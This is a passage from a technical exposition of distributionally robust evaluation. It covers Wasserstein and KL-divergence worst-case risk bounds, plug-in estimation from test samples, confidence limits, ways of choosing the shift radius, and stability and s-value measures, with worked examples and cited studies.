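A Wasserstein ball allows new inputs, provided that the data do not have to move too far to reach them. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (in other words, if it is Lipschitz with constant $L$), then every $Q$ with $W_1(P,Q)\le\eta$ satisfies

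$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+L\eta.$$

The tail of $P$ does not affect the increase in mean loss. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data a distance $t$ uses $\varepsilon t$ of the allowed transport and raises the mean loss by at most $L\varepsilon t$, so moving data farther gives no advantage.

This changes if the loss grows faster than distance. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, considers a linear model whose loss is the prediction error $|y-\theta\cdot x|$ raised to a power $a$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, written $W_p$, is the $p$-th root of the lowest average $p$-th power of the distance moved. At every positive radius, the worst-case risk is infinite if $p<a$ and finite if $p\ge a$. The worst-case squared error is therefore infinite under $W_1$, even around a finite sample. Moving a share $\eta/t$ of the data a distance $t$ uses the whole budget $\eta$ and raises the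 mean squared error by an amount proportional to $\eta t$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases. Under $W_2$, the root mean squared error increases by at most $\|\theta\|\eta$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the size of the coefficient vector.

The zero-one loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the model's decision boundary, but Chu gives a bound that still applies. The bound uses the largest increase in loss that moving any single data point a distance of at most $t$ can cause. The lowest concave function of $t$ that is never below this increase, evaluated at the radius $\eta$, bounds the rise in risk. If every correctly classified test point lies at least 0.5 from the nearest input that the model would misclassify, the bound is $\eta/0.5$, so a radius of 0.01 can add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate. A single correctly classified point close to the boundary makes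 the bound much worse, because the calculation uses the point whose loss can increase most.

Assumptions about how labels change when inputs move also matter. Chu can penalize or forbid label changes, so that each input may keep its label when it moves. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, instead assume covariate shift, under which a moved input gets the label distribution of its new location. They bound the increase in risk by the product of $\eta$ and the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the model.

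That bound is incorrect as stated, because the proof compares the losses at two inputs using the label distribution at only one of them. Suppose the label always equals the input, the model always predicts 0, and the loss is the absolute error. The model has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the bound allows no increase in risk. But moving all the data from input 0 to input 0.5 raises the risk from 0 to 0.5. A correct version needs the expected loss at each input, averaged over the labels at that input, to be Lipschitz.

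Bounding $W_1$ controls deep quantiles no better than bounding KL divergence, as the construction above shows. Bounding the Wasserstein distance of order infinity does control them, because it limits how far any part of the distribution may move. If the data are the scores themselves, no quantile can change by more than the radius. But this limit also excludes even a single distant outlier.

### Four shifts of one distribution

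A parcel service shows how the sets differ. Under $P$, 90% of parcels arrive on time, 9.9% arrive one day late and 0.1% arrive ten days late. The loss is the delay in days, with a mean of 0.109. The table gives the size of four possible shifts:

| Shift | Increase in mean delay | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Highest density ratio | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all parcels go from on time to one day late | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 0.100 |
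| 2% of all parcels go from on time to ten days late | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.40 | 21 | 0.200 |
| One-day delays become 1.2 days | 0.020 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 0.020 |
| 0.5% of all parcels go from on time to 100 days late | 0.500 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 0.500 |

Suppose the limits are 0.05 nats of KL divergence, 0.15 for the χ² divergence, a density ratio of 3, and 0.15 days for $W_1$. All four sets contain the extra one-day delays. Only the KL ball contains the extra ten-day delays. These are about as far from $P$ in nats as the one-day delays, but they make a rare outcome 21 times as likely. Only the Wasserstein ball contains the delays of 1.2 days, a value that never occurs under $P$.

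The worst-case mean delay is 0.341 days for the KL ball, 0.327 for the capped ratio, 0.277 for the χ² ball and 0.259 for the Wasserstein ball. None of these sets contains the 100-day delays. A total variation ball of radius 0.005 does, but it allows delays of any length, so its worst-case mean is infinite.

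## Estimating the worst-case loss from a sample

So far we have computed worst cases from a known distribution of the loss under $P$. A real test gives only the losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ on $n$ points drawn from $P$, which the model must not have seen in training. The plug-in estimate of the KL worst-case risk puts the sample average of $e^{\ell/\beta}$ in place of the true one:

$$\hat R(\rho)=\min_{\beta\ge0}\hat h(\beta),\qquad \hat h(\beta)=\beta\rho+\beta\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\beta}.$$

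Hu and Hong show that this estimate converges to $R(\rho)$ with probability 1 as $n$ grows, if $E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$. At a given sample size, it can still be far too low.

### The plug-in procedure

The estimate is the exact worst case for the empirical distribution of the test points, so the earlier results on the optimal temperature and on saturation apply to it unchanged. The calculation has four steps:

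1. Compute the losses, find the largest, $\ell_{\max}$, and count the $k$ points that attain it.
2. If $\rho\ge\log(n/k)$, the estimate is $\ell_{\max}$ and the calculation ends here.
3. Otherwise, find the $\beta$ at which the weights $w_i=e^{\ell_i/\beta}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\beta}$ use the whole budget, so that $\sum_i w_i\log(nw_i)=\rho$. The left side falls as $\beta$ rises, so one can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
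4. The estimate is the weighted average loss $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$. The weights show which test points produce it.

Suppose ten test points have seven losses of 0, two of 1 and one of 2. For a radius of 0.335 nats, the solution is $\beta=1$. Each loss of 0 gets weight 0.050, each loss of 1 gets 0.137, and the loss of 2 gets 0.373. The estimated worst-case expected loss is 1.020, the same as for the three-point distribution, but more than a third of the weight is on a single observation.

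Each trial value of $\beta$ takes one pass over the losses, and about 50 halvings come close to machine precision, so a million test points take only seconds. The main numerical danger is overflow, because double-precision arithmetic cannot represent $e^{\ell/\beta}$ once $\ell/\beta$ exceeds about 709. Subtracting $\ell_{\max}$ from every loss before taking exponentials leaves the weights unchanged and keeps every exponential at or below 1. If the search stops early, $\hat h(\beta)$ is safer to report than the weighted average, because $\hat h(\beta)$ is at least $\hat R(\rho)$ at any $\beta$, while the weighted average is too low whenever $\beta$ is too high.

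### Bias, variance and the largest observed loss

For a fixed $\beta$, the sample average of $e^{\ell/\beta}$ is unbiased. But the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality $\hat h(\beta)$ is too low on average. Minimising over $\beta$ lowers the estimate further, because the expected minimum of a random function is at most the minimum of its expectation. The plug-in estimate is therefore biased downward at every sample size.

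Its variance is, to first order,

$$\frac{\beta^2}{n}\left(\frac{E_P[e^{2\ell/\beta}]}{(E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}])^2}-1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the optimal temperature. For a classifier with 50 errors in 1,000 tests and a radius of 0.1 nats, the estimate is 17.3% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the error rate itself. The bias is only about 0.03 points.

The formula requires the exponential average to be finite at twice the optimal tilt. For an exponential loss with mean 1 this holds only for $\beta>2$, which means radii below 0.307 nats. The true worst case is finite at larger radii too, but there the sample average of $e^{\ell/\beta}$ has infinite variance. The table gives standard errors from the formula for 1,000 test points and two losses with standard deviation 1:

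| Radius ρ (nats) | Equivalent number of equally weighted points | Standard error, Gaussian loss | Standard error, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 990 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 905 | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 368 | 0.057 | Not finite |
| 3 | 50 | 0.26 | Not finite |

The second column is $ne^{-\rho}$. When the weights use the whole budget, their entropy is $\log n-\rho$, which is also the entropy of equal weights on $ne^{-\rho}$ points. With a budget of 3 nats, 1,000 tests provide roughly as much information about the worst case as 50 equally weighted points, mostly from the upper tail.

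The sample estimate of the worst-case expected loss is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches that maximum at a radius of $\log(n/k)$, where $k$ is the number of observations tied for the largest loss. This radius is at most $\log n$, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 points. If the loss is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the true worst case at 6.9 nats is 10.2, but the largest of 1,000 sampled losses averages only about 7.5.

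### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose a model fails on none of 1,000 test points, so every observed loss is 0. The plug-in estimate of the worst-case loss is then 0 at every radius, because the empirical distribution assigns failures probability zero, and so does every distribution in a KL ball around it.

The failure rate $p$ under $P$ may be above zero even though the test found no failures. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is at least 5% when $p$ is at most 0.30%, so 0.30% is the 95% upper confidence limit on $p$. The worst-case error rate increases with $p$, so putting this limit into the exact formula for the zero-one loss gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the worst case, which is 5.2% at a radius of 0.1 nats.

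| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Worst case at ρ = 0.01 | Worst case at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.52% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.28% | 1.8% |

Going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 divides the limit on the failure rate by about ten, but the worst case at 0.1 nats only falls from 5.2% to 2.8%. It falls less because a KL ball allows larger relative increases in the probability of rarer events.

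The same method works when there are failures. With 50 errors in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 6.3%, which gives a worst-case error rate of 19.6% at 0.1 nats, compared with the plug-in estimate of 17.3%. The method also works for any loss in $[0,1]$, because no such loss has a higher worst case than a zero-one loss with the same mean. If the resulting bound is too pessimistic, one can choose $\beta$ on half of the test data and compute an upper confidence limit for $E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}]$ on the other half. A poor choice of $\beta$ only loosens the result, because $h(\beta)$ is an upper bound for every $\beta$.

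### Sampling error and real shift

Researchers use divergence balls to allow for sampling error, when future data come from $P$ but we know $P$ only through a sample, or to allow for future data that come from a distribution other than $P$. In *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a review of the field, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) describe the general aim as protecting a decision-maker who knows the underlying distribution only in part, for example because an estimate of it is imprecise.

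For sampling error, the small-radius expansion suggests a radius. The plug-in worst case is approximately the sample mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho\hat V}$, where $\hat V$ is the sample variance. The usual one-sided 95% limit for a mean adds $1.645\sqrt{\hat V/n}$. The two agree when

$$\rho=\frac{1.645^2}{2n}\approx\frac{1.35}{n}.$$

For 1,000 test points this is 0.00135 nats. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong develop the idea in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016). They call it generalised empirical likelihood, after a method Art Owen introduced in 1988. They prove that, for a broad class of divergences, the lowest and highest means over a ball whose radius shrinks like $1/n$ form a confidence interval with the correct coverage in large samples. Their results also apply to the optimal value of an optimisation problem and to data with limited dependence over time.

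For continuous data, the ball around the sample never contains $P$, since it holds only distributions on the observed points. The interval still works because the radius is chosen only to cover a single mean. Covering the whole distribution takes a much larger radius. If the data fall into 100 categories, a 95% confidence region for all 100 probabilities needs about 0.062 nats at $n=1{,}000$, compared with 0.0019 for a two-sided interval for one mean. Hu and Hong note that such a region can be determined from data when the variable takes finitely many values, but that they had no such result for continuous distributions.

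A radius for real distribution shift should not shrink as $n$ grows, because more test data only improve our knowledge of $P$. For the classifier with 50 errors in 1,000 tests, the sampling radius gives a limit of 6.2%, but the error rate can exceed that limit if the new data's distribution is 0.1 nats away. A radius of 0.1 nats would be the sampling radius for only about 14 test points.

Papamichalis and colleagues compared the two kinds of radius in a simulation, using a Bayesian procedure to decide whether a random network had two communities or none. With $n = 12{,}800$ nodes and a weak community structure, the average posterior probability of a wrong decision was $5.4\times10^{-9}$. The worst case over a KL ball around the posterior was $4.0\times10^{-6}$ when the radius shrank in proportion to $1/n$ and 0.0019 when the radius stayed constant.

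### Why the reversed divergence suits sampling error

The plug-in estimate of the worst-case loss is the largest expected loss over all $Q$ with $D(Q\|\hat P)\le\rho$, where $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution. In *From Data to Decisions* (2021), Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn reverse the arguments and use all $Q$ with $D(\hat P\|Q)\le r$. Such a $Q$ must give positive probability to every observed point but may also give some to points not in the sample.

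If $n$ tests produce no failures, a distribution $Q$ with failure rate $q$ has $D(\hat P\|Q)=\log\frac{1}{1-q}$, so the highest failure rate in the reversed ball is $1-e^{-r}$. When $r=\log(20)/n$, that rate satisfies $(1-q)^n=0.05$, so it is exactly the 95% limit above.

Sanov's theorem explains the order of the arguments. If the data come from $Q$ and have finitely many possible values, the probability that the empirical distribution lands near some $P'$ is roughly $e^{-nD(P'\|Q)}$, where the observed distribution is the first argument and the true one is the second. A reversed ball of radius $r$ around the empirical distribution therefore contains every $Q$ under which the probability of landing near that empirical distribution is at least about $e^{-nr}$.

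The optimality theorem concerns estimates of the expected loss that depend continuously on the empirical distribution. For a fixed $r$, it requires the probability that the estimate falls below the true expected loss to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-nr}$, whatever the true distribution. The highest expected loss over the reversed ball meets this requirement, and no other estimate that meets it is ever lower.

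To see why, suppose some other estimate is lower at an empirical distribution $P'$. Then the reversed ball around $P'$ contains a distribution $Q$ with $D(P'\|Q) < r$ whose expected loss exceeds that estimate. If $Q$ is the true distribution, the sample resembles $P'$ with probability about $e^{-nD(P'\|Q)}$, and the estimate is then too low. This probability shrinks more slowly than $e^{-nr}$, so the estimate violates the requirement.

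When no loss can exceed a known limit $b$, the highest expected loss over the reversed ball is again a problem in one variable:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge b}\left\{\alpha-\exp\left(-r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(\alpha-\ell_i)\right)\right\}.$$

The worst case weights each observed point in proportion to $1/(\alpha-\ell_i)$ instead of $e^{\ell_i/\beta}$, and it may put the remaining probability on the loss $b$. With no failures and $b=1$, the minimum is at $\alpha=1$ and equals $1-e^{-r}$.

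The theorem fixes $r$ while $n$ grows, so the required confidence level rises towards 1. It does not prove that the same ball is optimal at a constant confidence level of 95%. With $r=\log(20)/1000$ and 50 errors in 1,000 tests, the reversed ball gives an upper limit of 6.9% on the error rate. Chernoff's inequality guarantees that this limit is valid, but it is higher than the exact limit of 6.3%.

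The theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the sample. If we use a reversed ball to limit real shift, it excludes data that leave out part of $P$, as noted earlier. To allow for both sampling error and shift, we can use the reversed ball for the sample and then the ordinary KL ball for the shift. The table for the zero-failure case does this, giving rates of 0.30% and then 5.2%.

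### Certificates for clients in federated regression

In federated learning, several clients build a shared predictor without handing over their raw data. *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients* (Jiang and Vidyashankar, 2026) studies whether a client benefits from mixing the shared predictor into its own. The client's gain is the resulting reduction in squared prediction error on a new observation. The average gain can be positive or negative, and the client estimates it on an independent audit sample.

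To allow for a change in the client's population, they look for the lowest expected gain over a KL ball around the audit distribution. They bound it from below by

$$\mu-\sqrt{2\rho v}-c\rho,$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the gain and $c$ limits its lower tail. This is the Bernstein bound from earlier with the signs reversed, and they call it a certificate. Its estimate uses the mean and variance in the audit sample. They stress that a positive estimate alone does not certify a benefit. The client needs a positive lower confidence bound, which they obtain by subtracting a multiple of the standard error.

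The standard error for comparing the two predictors a client already has needs to account only for randomness in the audit sample, while the standard error for the learning procedure's average gain must also account for randomness in the training data. In a test with two clients, 95% intervals for the average gain contained the true value in 94–95% of runs when they included both sources of error, but in only 59–76% when they ignored the training data.

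A further simulation tested the certificate itself, with 30 clients, 400 training observations per client and an audit sample of 500. The evaluation used 1,000 runs:

| Radius ρ (nats) | Average plug-in value of the lowest gain | Average certificate | Runs with a positive certificate | Coverage of the 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0606 | 0.0606 | 100% | 93.3% |
| 0.0051 | 0.0457 | 0.0454 | 100% | 93.4% |
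| 0.0405 | 0.0196 | 0.0171 | 98.6% | 93.7% |

The certificate is only slightly weaker than the full minimisation. Based on these averages, it would reach zero at a radius of about 0.08 nats. Coverage is slightly below 95%, and the simulation error of about 0.7 percentage points would not easily explain the shortfall. The shortfall also appears at radius 0, so the allowance for shift does not cause it.

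Jiang and Vidyashankar calculated $c=0.0181$ from the simulation's known distribution, but a real client would not know the true distribution. This matters little here, because $c\rho$ is at most 0.0007, but it could matter for gains with heavy lower tails or for larger radii. Their main theorem also requires the variance of the gain to be bounded away from zero. If every gain in an audit sample is the same, as in a test without failures, the estimated variance is zero and the square-root term disappears from the estimate.

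### Tilted posterior draws for network models

Papamichalis and colleagues apply the plug-in procedure to losses evaluated at draws from a Bayesian posterior. The posterior already reflects the uncertainty that remains after observing a network, so the KL ball around it allows for error in the model itself. The result is a worst-case posterior risk, not a confidence limit in the sense above. With few draws, it has the same downward bias and ceiling as any plug-in estimate.

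One study uses 124 brain scans, each turned into a network of regions with correlated activity. The decision is whether a model with two or three groups of regions describes the scan better. The switching radius is the smallest KL divergence from the posterior at which the choice reverses. Its median was 0.112 nats, with the middle half of the scans between 0.072 and 0.201. The study concludes that relatively small perturbations can reverse the preferred number of groups for roughly half of the scans.

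With only two models, however, the switching radius is just another way to write the posterior probability. The three-group model's median probability of 0.724 corresponds to a switching radius of 0.112 nats, the divergence of a fair coin from a coin with probabilities 0.276 and 0.724. Papamichalis and colleagues had reduced the weight of the evidence to a quarter to avoid extreme values. With full weight, the median probability would be about 0.98 and the median switching radius about 1.26 nats.

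A comparison with a third kind of model gave a switching radius of 6.21 nats for every scan. That model's posterior probability was often too small for the computer to represent, and 6.21 nats is the KL divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability one in a million. The figure therefore reflects an assumed minimum probability rather than the scans.

They also tested the method on simulated networks in which some nodes had many more links than others, using a model that ignored such differences. They estimated the leading eigenvalue, which indicates how easily an epidemic spreads. It exceeded a threshold in 67% of the simulated networks, but the posterior gave this event a probability of only 2%. Raising 2% to 67% takes a KL divergence of about 2.0 nats. Larger radii reduced the estimation error because the posterior estimate was too low and the tilt raised it. But tilting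 only reweights existing draws, so it cannot produce values that the posterior practically rules out. They had therefore lowered the threshold from 10.27 to 10.04, the 98th percentile of the posterior, so that some draws would exceed it.

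## How large a shift to allow for

The radius is the weakest input to a worst-case bound because it describes data that nobody has seen yet, and the bound depends heavily on it. For the classifier with a 5% error rate, increasing the radius from 0.01 to 1 nat raises the worst-case error rate from 8.4% to 55.6%. Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines for choosing the radius. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, call a principled choice a longstanding open problem. Radii that shrink like $1/n$ don't help because they cover only sampling error.

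### Estimating the size of past shifts

If we have data from several years or several sites, we can estimate the KL divergences between them and use the largest as the radius. This assumes that the next shift will be no larger than the past ones. A new sensor or a new group of users can suddenly make that assumption false.

$D(Q\|P)$ is easy to estimate when the data fall into a few categories. In the photograph example, the shares of day and night photographs were enough. But 20 yes-or-no features define about a million categories, and most samples leave many of them empty. A category that is rare under $P$ and common under $Q$ contributes a lot to $D(Q\|P)$, but its contribution is hard to estimate because a sample from $P$ contains few or no examples of it.

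*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) proves that if the two distributions are unrestricted, every estimator has an infinite worst-case mean squared error, even with only two categories. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) also finds that no estimator is consistent over all pairs of distributions. Both papers therefore assume a limit $c$ on the density ratio. With $S$ categories, the best estimator then needs more than about $S/\log S$ points from $Q$ and $cS/\log S$ from $P$. For a million categories and $c=20$, this is roughly 72,000 and 1.4 million points, ignoring constant factors. Assuming that no ratio exceeds 20 also limits the divergence to at most $\log20=3.0$ nats before anyone collects data.

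A standard estimator of the KL divergence for continuous data uses nearest neighbours. For each new data point, it compares the distance to the $k$-th nearest other new point with the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference point. If the reference point is much further away, the new data are denser there than the reference data. The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of distances, multiplied by the number of dimensions, plus a correction for the two sample sizes. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that this method converges at nearly the best possible rate. In high dimension that rate is still poor, because even the nearest neighbours are far away and the density changes over that distance. Multiplying by the dimension also magnifies errors. With 100 dimensions, a systematic error of 1% in the distance ratios changes the estimate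 by about 1 nat.

### Why samples cannot give an upper limit

Another method, based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, is to train a neural network $f$ to maximize $E_Q[f]-\log E_P[e^f]$ on samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that extremely rare events can dominate the average of $e^f$, and a sample may contain none of them. They also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose we know $Q$ completely, have $N$ samples from $P$, and want a lower bound on $D(Q\|P)$ that is valid with 99% confidence whatever the distributions are. Then, with probability at least 96%, that bound is at most $\log N$.

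To see why, replace $P$ with a distribution $\tilde P$ that draws from $Q$ with probability $1/N$ and from $P$ otherwise. The ratio $dQ/d\tilde P$ never exceeds $N$, so $D(Q\|\tilde P)$ is at most $\log N$, and a valid lower bound can exceed $\log N$ at most 1% of the time on data from $\tilde P$. A sample of $N$ points from $\tilde P$ has at least a 1/4 chance of containing nothing drawn from $Q$, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from $P$. The lower bound can therefore exceed $\log N$ at most 4% of the time on data from $P$.

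With 1,000 samples, then, nobody can certify without further assumptions that a divergence exceeds 6.9 nats, even if it does. The theorem doesn't rule out useful lower bounds near 0.1 nats, which is far below $\log N$. But a lower bound can't confirm that a proposed radius is large enough, because it can only show that the radius is too small.

An upper limit is even harder to establish. Suppose $Q$ equals $P$ except that one data point in a million is of a kind that $P$ rules out. The divergence is infinite, yet 1,000 points from $Q$ almost always look like 1,000 points from $P$. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) uses this kind of pair to prove that no finite sample can distinguish identical distributions from distributions with a large KL divergence. A 95% upper limit that is valid for all pairs must therefore be infinite at least 95% of the time, even when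 the two distributions are identical.

### Using past losses instead

If the later data have labels, we can avoid estimating the divergence between full data distributions. The worst-case risk depends only on the distribution of the loss, so we can compute the smallest radius at which the worst-case risk reaches the model's later average loss. If the 5% classifier had an error rate of 7% in one later year and 9% in another, the radii would be 0.0038 and 0.0138 nats.

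For the same classifier, this only repeats that its error rate reached 9%. The radius adds information only when we apply it to another model. With a radius of 0.0138 nats, a classifier with a 2% error rate could reach 4.7%. But the shift that raised the first model's error rate may have hurt the second model more, and we can't tell from the first model's losses. The divergence between the full data distributions would cover both models, though the bound would be looser and the estimate of the divergence unreliable.

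Two recent papers similarly calibrate the radius of balls based on moving probability. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recomputes the best decision and its worst-case loss at each candidate radius. It selects the radius by how often that worst-case loss covers the average loss on fixed batches of data, and notes that covering a batch average is different from covering the population mean. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets a Wasserstein radius vary with market conditions. In a portfolio experiment, the varying radius gave high coverage and was smaller on average than a fixed radius. Such calibration still carries over only to shifts that resemble those in the calibration data.

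### Detection errors and confidence levels

Hansen and Sargent choose how much misspecification to allow by asking how easily a statistician could have noticed it. The statistician uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether $n$ observations came from $P$ or from the worst-case distribution. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's two error probabilities. If it is low, the statistician would probably have noticed the worst case in the existing data, so one reduces the allowed misspecification until the probability rises to a chosen level such as 10% or 20%.

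For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance and a divergence of $\rho$, the detection-error probability is $\Phi(-\sqrt{n\rho/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. It equals 10% when $\rho=3.28/n$, which is 0.0033 nats for 1,000 observations and 0.16 nats for 20. This scale is sensible if the concern is that $P$ misdescribes the distribution that produced the past data, and that distribution will continue. It does not measure changes that have yet to happen. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner next month, the number of old scans is unrelated to how different the new ones will be.

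Hu and Hong find it useful to choose the radius $\rho$ by matching it to the probability $e^{-\rho}$, a correspondence familiar from entropic value-at-risk. A probability of 5% corresponds to a radius of 3.0 nats, and a radius of 0.5 nats corresponds to a probability of 61%. But this probability concerns single data points from an unchanged distribution. Neither it nor the detection-error probability measures how likely a shift is. Measuring that would require probabilities for the distributions that $Q$ might be.

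Restricting $P$ to a subgroup with share $\alpha$ gives a distribution $\log(1/\alpha)$ nats away, so a ball of radius $\rho$ contains every subgroup whose share is at least $e^{-\rho}$. If the model may end up serving only one group, and every candidate group makes up at least 20% of the test data, then a radius of $\log5=1.61$ nats is enough, provided nothing changes within the groups. But the ball also contains every other distribution within 1.61 nats, and the worst-case error rate of the 5% classifier is 73%. Testing each group separately would give a far more useful answer.

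### The smallest shift that crosses a threshold

Instead of fixing the radius, we can fix a loss that would be unacceptable and calculate how large a shift is needed to reach it. Moving a 5% error rate to 20% takes

$$0.2\log\frac{0.20}{0.05}+0.8\log\frac{0.80}{0.95}=0.140\text{ nats}.$$

Namkoong and colleagues define the stability of a system at a threshold $a$ as the smallest divergence that raises the expected loss to $a$:

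$$I_a(P)=\inf_Q\{D(Q\|P):E_Q[\ell]\ge a\}=\sup_\lambda\{\lambda a-\psi(\lambda)\}.$$

The formula holds for thresholds between the ordinary risk and the highest possible loss. When a tilted distribution has expected loss $a$, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original of any distribution with that expected loss. The formula therefore reverses the earlier worst-case calculation, starting from an expected loss and finding the smallest shift that produces it. Engineers can usually judge a tolerable cost or error rate better than a tolerable KL divergence in nats. Namkoong and colleagues compare the approach with the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the conclusion that smoking causes cancer gained credibility because only an implausibly strong hidden cause could otherwise have explained the link.

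The estimator replaces $\psi$ with its sample version and searches over one variable, $\lambda$. It overstates stability on average, for the same reason that the plug-in worst-case risk is too low. At a threshold of 20%, a model that makes no errors in 1,000 tests has an infinite estimated stability, but using the 95% upper limit on its error rate, 0.30%, gives 0.66 nats. For a model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 tests, using the upper limit of 6.3% reduces the stability from 0.140 to about 0.10 nats.

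High thresholds make estimation harder, because the answer then depends on a tail that the sample barely reaches. Namkoong and colleagues consider losses with tails that decay roughly like $e^{-sx}$, similar to a gamma distribution with shape $k$ between 1/2 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the estimation error shrinks like

$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\;k/(sa)\}}.$$

With $s=1$ and $k$ close to 1, the usual rate $n^{-1/2}$ holds for thresholds up to about 2. At a threshold of 4 the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data rather than 4 times as much. The rate slows once $e^{\lambda\ell}$ has infinite variance at the optimal tilt.

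No other estimator can do better across this class. The proof for high thresholds uses two distributions that have different stabilities but differ only far out in the tail, so samples are rarely enough to tell them apart. These rates also rely on the assumption that all distributions in the class share the same decay rate $s$. Without it, the error of any estimator can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$.

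### Tests of stability on queues and health surveys

In their first experiment, Namkoong and colleagues simulated a queue with one server and three types of job. Each job's cost grew with the square of its time in the system. They compared a simple rule based on the current cost of waiting and service speed, a neural network trained on the simulator, and first-come-first-served. The neural network had the lowest average cost at 1,869, compared with 1,904 for the rule and 2,337 for first-come-first-served. With the threshold set at about twice the network's average cost, the rule had the highest stability at 0.236 nats, followed by the network at 0.225 and first-come-first-served at 0.108.

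The gap between the rule and the network is small here but widens at higher thresholds. The rule also held up better than the network when Namkoong and colleagues simulated five specific shifts, including a sudden rise in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service.

The second experiment used a United States health survey. Three classifiers, trained on low-income respondents from 2015, predicted whether a person had visited a doctor's office in the two weeks before the survey. The threshold was an error rate of 44%, about three times the rate on the test data. Namkoong and colleagues allowed only the distribution of a few core variables to change, such as employment, health status and home visits by health professionals. Given those variables, everything else stayed the same. The last column below shows what the two-coin formula gives when any shift is possible:

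| Model | Test error | Stability, core variables only (nats) | Stability, any shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

The boosted trees got much worse on data from later years, while the other two models stayed steady. The trees relied too heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed a lot. The restricted measure therefore identified the fragile model, which the unrestricted one would have ranked first. With zero-one loss, unrestricted stability depends only on the test error, so two models with the same error rate get the same stability. The restricted measure succeeded because it used knowledge of which variables were likely to change. But logistic regression and the random forest performed similarly in later years despite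 their different stabilities.

Interpreting stability also requires judgement. A value of 0.140 nats is the distance to the nearest distribution with a 20% error rate, but a larger shift can do less harm, as the photograph example showed. One can at least consider whether the data points that gain weight in the tilted distribution could plausibly become that common.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. They ask for the smallest shift that would bring a parameter to zero, so that its sign might change, and report $s=e^{-D}$, where $D$ is that smallest divergence. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For a mean, the formula is

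$$s=\inf_\lambda E_P[e^{\lambda Z}].$$

Setting $Z=\ell-a$ gives $e^{-I_a(P)}$, so the classifier with a 20% threshold has an s-value of 0.87.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to a KL divergence below 0.51 nats. By this rule, a 5% error rate is unstable for any error threshold below about 38%. They base the 0.6 cutoff on their experience and say that a cutoff should generally depend on how much shift one expects between settings, so the rule is another convention for choosing the radius.

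A directional s-value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable to change. Anscombe's quartet illustrates this with four small data sets that have almost identical regression slopes of 0.5 and the same p-value of 0.002. In the first set, a general shift of 0.77 nats reduces the slope to zero, but no change in the distribution of $x$ alone can do so. In the second set, the points follow a curve, and changing the distribution of $x$ by 0.46 nats reduces the slope to zero. If a finding is sensitive to one variable, a researcher can collect summary statistics on that variable in the new population and update the estimate.

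### A guarantee that weakens with distance

Robust satisficing also starts from an acceptable loss, but it limits the damage from shifts of every size. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, choose a target $t$ and look for the smallest $\beta$ such that

$$E_Q[\ell]\le t+\beta\,D(Q\|P)\qquad\text{for every }Q\text{ absolutely continuous with respect to }P.$$

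They take $P$ to be the empirical distribution. By the Gibbs formula, the condition holds exactly when the entropic risk at temperature $\beta$ is at most $t$. For the 5% classifier and a target of 10%, the smallest temperature is 0.73:

| Divergence from P (nats) | Exact worst-case error rate | Satisficing guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 10.7% |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 17.3% |
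| 1 | 55.6% | 83.0% |

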